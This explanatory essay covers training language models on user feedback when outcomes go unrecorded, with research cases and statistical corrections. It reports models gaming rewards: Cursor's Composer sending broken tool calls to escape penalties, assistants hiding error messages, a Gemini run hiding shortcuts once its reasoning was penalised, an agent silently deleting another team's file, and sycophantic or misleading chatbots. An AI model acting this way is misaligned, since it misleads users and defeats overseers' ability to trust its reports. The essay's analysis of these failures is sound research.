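*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers at Google who used an in-house coding assistant. The developers sent about 36,000 messages and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of the answers, or 0.6%. An automatic search for praise or frustration in their follow-up messages found a signal in about 8% of turns, nearly all of it negative. But a third of the conversations consisted of a single request, with no follow-up to search, so this method can't distinguish developers who got the right answer from those who left with a broken one.

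The company therefore has to decide how to count answers that get no logged reaction, and whether it overestimates or underestimates the quality of its answers depends on what it logs. Suppose 1,000 users each get one answer, and 800 answers are good. One company logs only complaints, and 10% of the users with a bad answer complain. Another logs only copying, and 30% of the users with a good answer copy it.

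| What the company logs | Events in the log | Silence counts as | Apparent success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 20 | Success | 98% | 80% |
| Copying | 240 | Failure | 24% | 80% |

Like the emergency department's file, the complaint log undercounts failures, recording only 10% of them. The copying log overcounts them, much as the Kenyan HIV records overcounted dropouts by including patients who had moved to another clinic.

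Uneven recording can reverse a ranking, as with the patients on the two sides of town. Suppose one way of writing a script crashes at once for 10% of users, and 40% of them complain. Another way runs but corrupts data for 20% of users, who find out a week later and don't complain. The complaint rates are 4% and zero, so training on complaints favours the script that fails twice as often. (Models can also change their behaviour to escape negative feedback, which a later section covers.) If training instead uses a log of what users copy, it favours answers that are easy to copy. A finished email would score higher than a question about who will read it, even if the question would have led to a better email.

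The feedback that users do give is also hard to use. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in just over 100 real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. Criticism was common late in long conversations, and praise was rare. Some of the praise came from people who had persuaded a model to comply with a harmful request and were encouraging it to continue, so a developer who counted praise as success would reward that compliance. When GPT-4o-mini was used to detect feedback automatically, it found only 36% of the messages that contained any, so a developer relying on it would miss many complaints that users had typed into the chat.

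Liu and colleagues also trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to favour answers that users had praised over answers they had criticised. Vicuna's score barely changed on a test of short questions, but on WildBench, which has longer and harder ones, it fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the collection used for training. Mistral improved on most of the comparisons.

Another experiment used what the complaints said. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the criticised WildChat answers, either with the user's complaint in view or from scratch. Vicuna scored higher on the short questions after training on the rewrites that used the complaint (6.86 against 6.38), but lower on WildBench (23.4 against 28.0). Perhaps training a model to guess at unspoken wishes makes it follow detailed instructions less closely. Both trained models had about seven billion parameters and were already old at the time,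 so a stronger model might make better use of the same complaints.

### Guessing what silent users thought

Instead of treating all silence alike, a developer can estimate how likely each silent user was to be satisfied. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method for this called ImplicitRM, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML. It assumes that a user copies an answer only if the user is satisfied with it (G = 1) and is also inclined to act on that satisfaction (A = 1). Then

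copy = G × A

This has the same form as Y = Y* × C, except that the log now captures successes instead of failures. It puts users into four groups, and only one of them leaves a trace:

| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Copies | Silent |
| Dissatisfied | Silent | Silent |

ImplicitRM trains two networks. One estimates g, the probability that the user is satisfied with a given answer to a given prompt, and the other estimates a, the probability that the user is inclined to act. A user who copied the answer was satisfied, by assumption. For a user who did not,

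P(satisfied | no copy) = g(1 − a) / (1 − g · a)

Suppose g is 80%. If users copy 95% of the good answers to factual questions, silence after a factual answer lowers the probability of satisfaction to 17%. If they copy only 5% of the good answers in casual conversation, silence lowers it only to 79%. The method therefore gets a lot of information from silence where users usually copy good answers, and almost none where they rarely do.

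These probabilities serve as partial labels. Let w be 1 for a copied answer and the probability above for any other. Training adjusts the first network to minimise the average of

−[w · log g + (1 − w) · log(1 − g)]

A matching formula trains the second network, and the procedure alternates between recalculating the group probabilities and updating both networks. Wang and colleagues proved that if the estimated group probabilities are correct, the objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective a developer would use if every user's satisfaction were known.

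That condition is hard to meet, because the log records only the copy rate, g × a. A copy rate of 4% could mean that 80% of users are satisfied and 5% of those copy, or that 8% are satisfied and half of those copy. If the networks start from the first guess, the average label is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.79, or about 0.80; if they start from the second, it is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.04, or about 0.08. Both averages match the starting guess, so training on that kind of answer alone would leave either guess in place. To tell them apart, the method has to rely on patterns across many different prompts and answers.

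For their tests, the researchers simulated the users' feedback. They took three datasets whose answers already had ratings, treated the ratings as true satisfaction, and drew at random which satisfied users would "copy". They then checked how well each method recovered the ratings of other answers. The measure is R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that the predictions explain:

| Dataset | Silence counted as dissatisfaction | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
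|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement came from not treating silence as dissatisfaction, a mistake several older methods also avoid. The improvement was greatest when feedback was scarce. On UltraFeedback, the gap between ImplicitRM and the simplest method was about 0.65 when a tenth of satisfied users acted, and 0.10 when nine tenths did. A language model trained with ImplicitRM's rewards also did better on HarmBench, a safety test, scoring 0.93 compared with 0.84 for one trained with the simplest method's rewards.

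No real user copied anything in these experiments, so they don't show how well the method would work when people copy an answer to check it or complain about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every copy as approval. A more basic limit is that the method estimates satisfaction at the time of the conversation. The user with the backup script was satisfied then, and may well have copied the script.

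### When early approval points the wrong way

An early signal can be misleading. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the online marketplace Thumbtack that chose one of about five versions of a push notification for each user. It used a contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks an option based on data about the user, receives the reward for that option only, and adjusts its later choices. The company wanted conversions, such as bookings, within 30 days. That feedback came too slowly for the bandit to learn from, so the system used a same-day signal instead.

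Users with a stronger same-day signal were more likely to convert. Across the versions, however, the rank correlation between the average same-day reward and the conversion rate was about −0.8, so the messages that did best on the first day tended to do worst over the month. An invented example shows how both can be true:

| | Users | Tapped the message | Booked after tapping | Booked without tapping | All bookings |
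|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Message B | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 18 | 48 |

Of the users who tapped, 17% made a booking, compared with 1.5% of those who did not, so taps predict bookings very well for individual users. But message A gets twice as many taps as message B, so a bandit rewarded for taps would learn to send A to everyone, even though A gets 20 fewer bookings.

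The evidence from the real system is thin. Five items in random order produce a rank correlation of −0.8 or lower about once in 15 tries, and Lee and colleagues describe the case as underpowered. In a later test, a one-day reward would again have promoted messages that were middling or poor after 25 days, but the messages differed so little that their order at 25 days was itself uncertain. The researchers then built a synthetic case in which the early reward had a correlation of +0.77 with the outcome for individual users. A policy that maximised this reward chose the worst option and got half as many conversions as choosing at random. The synthetic case proves that such a reversal can happen but gives no estimate of how often it does.

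The obvious remedy is to wait for the real outcome, but waiting slows learning. In another of their simulations, a bandit that received its rewards 14 days late had still not settled on a good policy after 60 days. A company like Cursor, which updates its model every few hours, would lose most of that speed by waiting.

The best-known case from a deployed language model is an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late April 2025 and withdrew within days. The sycophantic new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.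 An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more briefly that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Other evaluations also looked good, but none of those that could affect a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions. Immediate approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release, much as a hospital might retrain and test a model on the same incomplete file.

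OpenAI called this an early assessment and named several changes that may have contributed, so the case does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and the rollback began on Monday. But a user who quit a job because the model had praised the idea might not regret it for months. OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily in future, which would help only with users who stay long enough to express it.

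### Shopping advice with and without hindsight

To find out what a short-term reward does to users, researchers need to know both how people rated the advice and how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a simulated shop in which they could measure both. (The paper appeared in the 2026 *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*.) Each user needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose among three. The chatbot has a full description of each product, but the user has to ask about them. The user then buys one or leaves, and gets a true utility of:

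- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product without the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so that the best possible purchase scores 1

A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the users and judged which of two conversations it preferred. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, as the chatbot. The method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on people's preferences, with simulated users in place of people. Satisfaction here runs from −1 to 1:

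| What the user knew when rating | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| A simulated outcome as well | 0.41 | 0.18 |

When training used immediate ratings, satisfaction rose almost to its maximum while true utility fell to an average of −0.71. No purchase can score below −1, so at least 71% of the simulated users bought a product without the feature they needed. In one example, the chatbot said that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

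A method that learned directly from a fixed set of comparisons did less damage, with a utility of −0.51. The method that did worse kept generating new answers and scoring them with a reward model, which is closer to how a company trains on live use.

Liang and colleagues attribute the result to the timing of the rating. The user rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, before anyone knows how the purchase will turn out, so the rating depends on a prediction that the chatbot's own words influence. Training then rewards the chatbot for raising false hopes. In their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the rating comes only after a "world model" has simulated what follows the user's decision. The user might find, for example, that the new television lacks 8K resolution. The world model can work without seeing the chatbot's side of the conversation, so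 the chatbot's claims cannot make the simulated outcome more favorable.

The researchers then tested two versions of another small model, Llama 3 8B, with 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios. Half used the version trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used the version trained with simulated hindsight. Participants chatted with the model, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which determined the regret rate.

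| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that saw only the first rating would find almost no difference between the two chatbots, and might pick the one that misled people. For that chatbot, the first rating had no significant correlation with how well the purchase turned out.

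The study was simpler than real shopping. The researchers assigned each participant a requirement and prepared the chatbot's answers in advance. Every buyer learned the outcome in the same session, so the capture rate was 100%, whereas a real shop might never hear from a disappointed customer.

### Whether simulated consequences can replace real ones

Simulated outcomes would be very useful to a developer who cannot observe real ones, and in the shop they did not need to be especially accurate. When the researchers replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own 7B model, which predicted outcomes less well, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Training with hindsight also helped outside shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, the Llama 3 chatbot averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

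Liang and colleagues also worked out how much an evaluator can miss by looking only N steps ahead. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which each further step counts for less, and let r_max and r_min be the largest and smallest reward in a single step. The error in comparing two chatbots is then at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total value is at most 10. The error is at most 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.4 after 30. But the bound shrinks only because later events count for less. It also assumes that the evaluator sees what really happens in those N steps, while a simulator only predicts it.

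The world model can easily predict the outcome in the shop, because the researchers wrote the answer into the product's description. To simulate the user with the backup script, it would have to predict that the script would delete the wrong file a week later. A model that could predict this could have warned the user beforehand. If the chatbot and the world model both wrongly treat two medicines as safe together, the simulated patient recovers and the dangerous advice earns a good rating. Such shared errors are most likely when the chatbot's own model runs the simulation. A simulator trained on the first hospital's file would likewise predict an uneventful recovery for the stroke patient across town.

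Simulated hindsight therefore works against failures in which the chatbot gains by misleading people about something the simulator can check. The simulation adds no new facts about the world, so it cannot reveal a mistake that nobody involved in the training knows about. The researchers also expect simple simulations to fall short when consequences unfold over many stages.

### The case for learning from users anyway

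Despite these problems, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should do more learning from live use. They reason that the world is too complicated for any model to master before release, and that it keeps changing afterwards, partly in response to the model itself. If a reward signal is still available after release, they argue, ignoring it makes the model perform worse than it could. They add that a fixed model is not a safe default, because its decline also carries risks.

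They support this with two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code as a developer types, handles over 400 million requests a day and uses developers' responses to update its model about every two hours. After one update, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made. The ride company Lyft used a similar approach to match drivers with passengers, which increased its revenue by more than $30 million a year and shortened passengers' waits.

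Lyft's results are stronger evidence than Cursor's. Lyft soon learns whether a driver reached the passenger and completed the ride, so it receives nearly all the outcomes that matter to it. It also compared the new system with the old one by switching between them. Cursor's acceptance rate was both the training target and the measure of success, and a user can accept code that breaks a month later. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to cases where a reward signal "exists and can be trusted", but they count suggestion acceptance rates and clicks as reliable feedback, which the shopping and notification studies give reason to doubt.

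A training method might still cope if some feedback is missing. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, tested this with an AI assistant that does office and research tasks and gets feedback once per task. A larger language model plays the user and can see a hidden list of criteria. After the feedback, the assistant repeats the task seven times in isolated copies of the workspace. A frozen copy of the original model uses the feedback to write a marking scheme and scores the seven attempts, and the assistant learns from those scores.

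In one test, the researchers withheld feedback on a randomly chosen half of the 320 training tasks and based the marking scheme for those tasks on the task description alone. The assistant still did much better on new research tasks than the untrained model, which scored 21.3 out of 100. That gain is less impressive given that an assistant that never received user feedback reached 28.2. With full feedback, the score after 300 tasks was 32.6, so about 60% of the improvement seems not to have depended on the user.

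Feedback missing at random is also easier to handle, because it leaves the observed failure rate roughly unchanged. Suppose the assistant does 60 of 100 tasks well and 40 badly. If half the feedback disappears at random, about 30 good results and 20 bad ones remain, and the failure rate still looks like 40%. If users instead give feedback on 45 of the good results and only 5 of the bad ones, half is still missing, but the failure rate looks like 10%. The assistant would then fall back on the task description mostly for tasks it had done badly, where a user's correction would have been most useful.

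A failure that appears a week later is harder still, because the user has already said that the work was fine, and the marking scheme would reward more work like it. Tan and colleagues came closest to this case in a second test, where the simulated user gave deliberately misleading comments on up to 80% of tasks. The assistant still scored 29.0, but the numerical score that came with each comment stayed accurate. The researchers could run the harder test with the same setup, since their simulated user can identify bad work and could be told to praise it.

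## Models that learn to avoid being scored

In the cases so far, failures go unrecorded by accident. A patient goes to another hospital because it is nearer, or a user closes the window before a bug appears. Ordinary retraining fits a model to whatever labels arrive and does not reward it for changing which ones arrive. Reinforcement learning can, because an unseen failure earns a higher reward than a reported one.

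### What an unseen failure costs

Suppose a company gives its coding model a reward of −1 for each failure that reaches its records and 0 for everything else. If f is the failure rate and c is the capture rate, then

expected penalty per task = f × c

Training can raise the reward by lowering either number. Halving the failure rate and halving the capture rate are worth exactly the same.

In the earlier example, the script that corrupted data won because nobody complained about it. A less reliable behaviour can win even if users report some of its failures. Say a user's program crashes because it can't find a data file. The model can repair the code that looks for the file. This fails 10% of the time, and users report 80% of those failures because the program crashes again. Or the model can make the program ignore the error and continue with blank data. This gives wrong results 25% of the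 time, but users notice only 20% of those failures soon enough to complain.

| | Failure rate | Capture rate | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the code | 10% | 80% | 0.08 |
| Ignore the error | 25% | 20% | 0.05 |

Training favours the second fix even though it fails two and a half times as often, and would do so at any capture rate below 32%. Giving +1 for every apparent success doesn't help, because the expected reward is then 1 − 2fc, which is 0.84 for the repair and 0.90 for ignoring the error.

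A model can learn to do this without planning to deceive anyone. During training it sometimes tries one fix and sometimes the other. The second is penalized less often, so each update makes it a little more common.

A model gains most from hiding failures on the tasks it is worst at. If each recorded failure carries a penalty of 1, lowering the capture rate by ten percentage points reduces the expected penalty per task by 0.005 when the model fails 5% of the time, and by 0.08 when it fails 80% of the time. A low capture rate also weakens the incentive to improve. If users report only one failure in five, preventing a failure reduces the penalty by an average of 0.2, when it should reduce it by 1.

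### How Cursor's model escaped its penalties

Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, on users' responses as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues describe two ways the model learned to avoid a bad score.

The first involved tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to send a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail the task, because discarded examples carried no penalty.

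If success earns +1 and failure −1, a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4. An example with a broken call is discarded and counts as 0, so breaking the call has a higher expected reward than attempting the task whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

Training could encourage broken calls even though Cursor had thrown away the examples of them. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how, but a simple process would be enough. The probabilities of everything the model might do next add up to 100%, so each penalty for an honest attempt makes trying less likely and something else more likely. On hard tasks, honest attempts are repeatedly penalised and broken calls never are, so broken calls can become more common without being directly rewarded.

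Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, it is never better than trying.

The user may well have seen the call fail, but Cursor's cleaning rule later discarded all records of this kind of failure. Discarding suspect records also worked best among the remedies in the intensive care simulation by Adam and colleagues. However, Composer's training method gave the model an advantage when its records were discarded, while theirs did not.

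In the second, subtler case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, and it couldn't lose reward for code it had not written. Asking instead of editing resembles refusing a loan, because neither produces an outcome to score.

Cursor could not simply penalise questions, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to hold back from editing never reversed. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would have fallen steeply without intervention. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

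Monitoring worked here because a falling edit rate is easy to see. With the fix that ignores an error, the number of edits would stay the same and complaints would fall, as would also happen with a real improvement.

### What real users can catch

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use increases the risk of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted, because a model can learn to exploit every step between the user's reaction and the final reward. But they argue that cheating is also harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing else contradicts it. Real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack in effect alerts the developer to a problem.

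This argument is good for failures that users notice, where the capture rate is already high, but weak for those they don't. Jackson and colleagues describe the discovery of only one of the two escapes, which they found through monitoring, not complaints. They also limit their claim to cases where the reward captures what users want, which is in doubt when a failure appears late.

Composer also receives feedback only within about an hour of suggesting an edit, so a defect that appears the next day doesn't count against it. Cursor expects this to change as models take on longer tasks and users check on them only every few hours. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because users would be judging finished work. That should expose edits that look fine separately but don't work together, though not defects that take weeks to appear.

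Cursor tested the results on its users with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product. The test of Composer 1.5 found these changes:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stayed in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

The test is reasonable evidence that users reacted better to the updated model, but it can't show whether the model failed less often or its failures became harder to notice. If 10% of answers fail and users complain about half of those failures, a 3.13% fall in complaints could mean that the failure rate dropped to 9.7% or that users complained about only 48.4% of failures. The other quality measure has the same weakness, since a bug that nobody has found also stays in the code.

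Training a model away from live users depends less on what those users notice, but the model can still learn unwanted habits. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, with rewards for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice. During this training, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used only the terminal and ignored its other tools. Cursor watched for such habits and added rewards to counter them when needed. It also built a test for whether the model edits code when the user has only asked a question, which is the opposite of Composer's earlier fault.

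Cursor uses live data because simulation is also imperfect. According to Jackson and colleagues, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

### When training rewards what looks good

The theory behind these cases predates Cursor's account. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback when the person giving the feedback sees only part of what happened.

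Lang and colleagues assume that the person sees some evidence, such as a log, and forms a belief about what probably happened, whereas earlier analyses assumed that the person sees everything. Let G be the true value of an attempt and G_obs the value the person expects it to have, given the evidence. The person compares two attempts and is more likely to prefer the one with the higher G_obs. Lang and colleagues proved that, if the same events always produce the same evidence, training favours the behaviour that looks best to the person on average (the one with the highest average G_obs), even with unlimited comparisons.

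In one of their examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, which lets programs use the graphics card for general calculations. It can attempt the CUDA installation normally or add a short instruction that suppresses error messages. The evaluator reads only the log. If the log shows that the driver was installed but doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped after the driver or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error.

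The assistant earns 1 point for installing the driver and another 10 for a working CUDA installation. It loses 5 points for a failed installation, or 6 if it hid the failure. The totals are 11 for complete success, −4 for a visible failure, −5 for a hidden one and 1 for stopping after the driver.

Suppose the installation works half the time, and the evaluator thinks a log that doesn't mention CUDA is equally likely to mean a success (1) or a hidden failure (−5). The evaluator gives such a log the average, −2, and gives a visible failure −4. When the installation fails, hiding the error therefore raises the score from −4 to −2, even though it makes the outcome worse.

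Now suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is suspicious and thinks that such a log hides a failure nine times out of ten. These are the average values of each behaviour:

| | True value, trusting case | Apparent value, trusting case | True value, suspicious case | Apparent value, suspicious case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
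| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the trusting case, the assistant should try to install CUDA and show any errors, but training selects for hiding them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the assistant looks better than it would with the best behaviour because the evaluator overestimates it by more on average. Here the evaluator overestimates it by 1.5 points.

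When the evaluator is suspicious, the assistant should stop after installing the driver, because installing CUDA will probably fail. But the evaluator may take stopping as a sign of a hidden failure, so training favors trying to install CUDA with any errors left visible, even though this fails nine times out of ten. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The evaluator underestimates the assistant less, but the assistant achieves less than it could have.

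They proved that if training picks a behaviour that is not the best, and would not have picked the best one, that behaviour must show at least one of these two faults. Making the evaluator more suspicious is therefore not a safe remedy. With these point values, hiding errors stops being advantageous once the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely, but that much suspicion also penalises an assistant that sensibly stopped. A company that counts every silent user as dissatisfied makes a similar mistake.

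Lang and colleagues tested a training method adjusted to account for what the evaluator can't see, using simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training chose the wrong behaviour in all four test cases, while the adjusted method chose the right one in three. In the trusting case above, the assistant trained with the adjusted method still hid the errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices can't reveal how much they would value one over the other, and more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. The adjusted method chose the right behaviour in the suspicious case, but Lang and colleagues attribute that to luck.

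Real evaluators don't calculate expected values, and the proof describes where ideal training would end up, not how quickly a real model would get there. It also assumes that every attempt can receive a score, so it doesn't cover Composer's broken tool calls, which received none. It does apply when someone rates a chatbot before learning how its advice turned out, as in the shopping study.

### A penalty on written reasoning

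Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this reasoning to look for shortcuts, such as making a test pass without fixing the code. They may be tempted to penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

Google did this by accident in one training run, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The 61% is the drop in how often hacking-related terms appeared, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Meanwhile, signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves increased by 26%.

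If those signs rose in step with the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

The model was taking about a quarter more shortcuts, but a developer who counted only those mentioned in its reasoning would see a 10% improvement, and one who counted suspicious words would see a much larger one. The capture rate had fallen from 89% to 64%, which more than offset the rise in the failure rate.

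The penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning from the scoring, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. However, the evidence for both the size of the effect and its cause comes from very few runs, and the affected run was small and not part of any production model.

Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cursor did the opposite and solved its problem by adding broken tool calls to what it scored. The two decisions are consistent because a broken call is itself a failure, so penalising it can train the model to fail less. A sentence about a shortcut is only evidence of a failure, and penalising it can train the model to omit the sentence but still take the shortcut.

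Current models differ widely in how often they take such shortcuts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan, which ran models through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion, so whoever asked for the space would have seen a completed task.

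The low figure shows that a capable model need not cheat often. But Gray Swan designed the scenarios and could check for the missing file, whereas a company that learns from live use may never hear from the other team. Good behaviour under inspection also may not carry over to live use. Experiments in *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, found that whether the model DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability.

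## Statistical corrections and what they assume

The emergency department in the running example can't check on the 24 missed strokes that other hospitals treated, so any estimate of its model's sensitivity depends on data or assumptions from outside its records.

The hospital scanned 1,000 of its 10,000 dizzy patients and found 120 strokes. It sent 9,000 home, and 56 of them came back with a stroke. It has no outcome for the other 8,944.

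### From no assumption to a known capture rate

Sensitivity is 120 divided by 120 plus the number of missed strokes. The more the hospital is willing to assume about that number, the narrower the range:

| Assumption | Missed strokes | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 to 9,000 | 1.3% to 68% |
| At least half of missed strokes return to the same hospital | 56 to 112 | 52% to 68% |
| Between 60% and 80% return | 70 to 93 | 56% to 63% |
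| Exactly 70% return | 80 | 60% |

The first row allows for all 8,944 patients having had a stroke, which is absurd but can't be ruled out from the file. The upper end is more useful. If the recorded strokes are real, the model's sensitivity on these patients is at most 68%, so a hospital that requires 75% can reject the model without assuming anything about the missing outcomes.

The last row corrects only for patients who went home, dividing their 56 recorded strokes by 0.7. Dividing all 176 recorded strokes by 0.7 would also inflate the count of caught strokes, so sensitivity would stay at 68%.

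Even with the right capture rate, the correction is accurate only on average. If each of 80 missed strokes has a 70% chance of returning, the number that return will usually be between 48 and 64. The corrected sensitivity would then range from 57% to 64%.

Using a rate from another setting introduces error. Kaiser's records included 79% of the strokes among its discharged dizzy patients, but that figure is based on 94 strokes in a network of 13 medical centers. Using it here would give an estimate of 71 missed strokes instead of 80.

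### Why the records cannot supply the rate

The file shows strokes in 0.62% of the patients sent home. That could mean 56 strokes if the file captures all of them, 80 if it captures 70%, or 560 if it captures 10%, and the file would look the same each time. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, call estimating the rate from such data an ill-defined problem, because missing labels can mean either that few cases are positive or that few positive cases get a label.

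Methods that estimate the capture rate from the records therefore add an assumption, commonly that some kind of case is always positive. For example, if every patient with a certain kind of file had a stroke, the capture rate would be the share of those patients with a recorded stroke.

Among patients the model judged safe, there is no group in which everyone had a stroke. A method that assumes there is one would take the highest recorded rate in any group sent home, say 3.4%, as the capture rate. It would then conclude that everyone in that group had a stroke and put the number of missed strokes at about 1,650. Data from flagged patients can't correct this estimate, because the hospital scanned all of them and captured every stroke.

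### When the capture rate varies

If the capture rate differs between patients but the hospital knows each patient's rate, it can weight the records. Bekker and colleagues write the rate for a patient with file x as e(x). A recorded failure then stands for 1/e(x) failures, of which 1/e(x) − 1 went unrecorded. Their method puts each recorded failure into the training data twice, once as a failure with weight 1/e(x) and once as a success with the negative weight 1 − 1/e(x).

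In the earlier example, the hospital recorded 50% of failures on the far side of town and 90% on the near side. The 20 recorded failures on the far side get a weight of 2, so they count as 40. Their 20 negative copies cancel 20 of the 980 apparent successes, leaving 960, so the total is still 1,000 patients. On the near side, 27 failures become 30, so the far side is again correctly ranked as riskier.

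Now suppose the hospital knows only the overall recording rate, 47 out of 70 failures, and applies this 67% to both sides. It estimates 30 failures on the far side and 40 on the near side, which gives the correct total but still ranks the two sides in the wrong order.

Underestimating the rate causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same amount. Bekker and colleagues show that the error from each true failure is proportional to 1 − e/ê, where e is the true rate and ê is the assumed rate. If the true rate is 70%, assuming 50% gives an estimate of 112 missed strokes, which is 32 too many. Assuming 90% gives 62, which is 18 too few.

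To estimate a varying capture rate, Bekker and colleagues assume that it depends on fewer features than the risk does. Capture might depend only on age and address, while risk also depends on blood pressure. Fixing the overall level still requires one of the earlier assumptions. The method also fails if capture depends on something missing from the file, such as whether the patient was angry about the first visit.

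Jeong and colleagues could measure the rate instead of assuming it because UK Biobank had tested every participant's blood sugar. Among people with diabetes-range blood sugar, 99% of those whose doctor had ordered the same test in the previous year had a record of diabetes, compared with 39% of the rest, so assuming one rate for everyone would be badly wrong.

They then used the measured rates to correct models trained on recorded diagnoses. The correction helped find more people with poor kidney function or anaemia. But training directly on the blood results worked at least as well in every comparison, and better in some. When only a random tenth of the training participants had blood results, direct training was still better for anaemia and no different for the other two conditions. A hospital that has enough independent tests to estimate its capture rate may do better to train on the tests.

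### Learning from people who decide differently

When nobody observed the outcome, as with a jailed defendant, there is no capture rate to divide by. But another judge might have released the same person. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a method based on this idea.

Suppose a court assigns 100 defendants at random to each of two judges. The strict judge releases 70, and 12 of them skip trial. The lenient judge releases 90. To test a model at the strict judge's release rate, a researcher starts with the lenient judge's 90 and counts as jailed the 20 the model rates riskiest. The lenient judge released the other 70, so the court knows whether they skipped trial. If 9 of them did, the model did better than the strict judge with the same number of people jailed.

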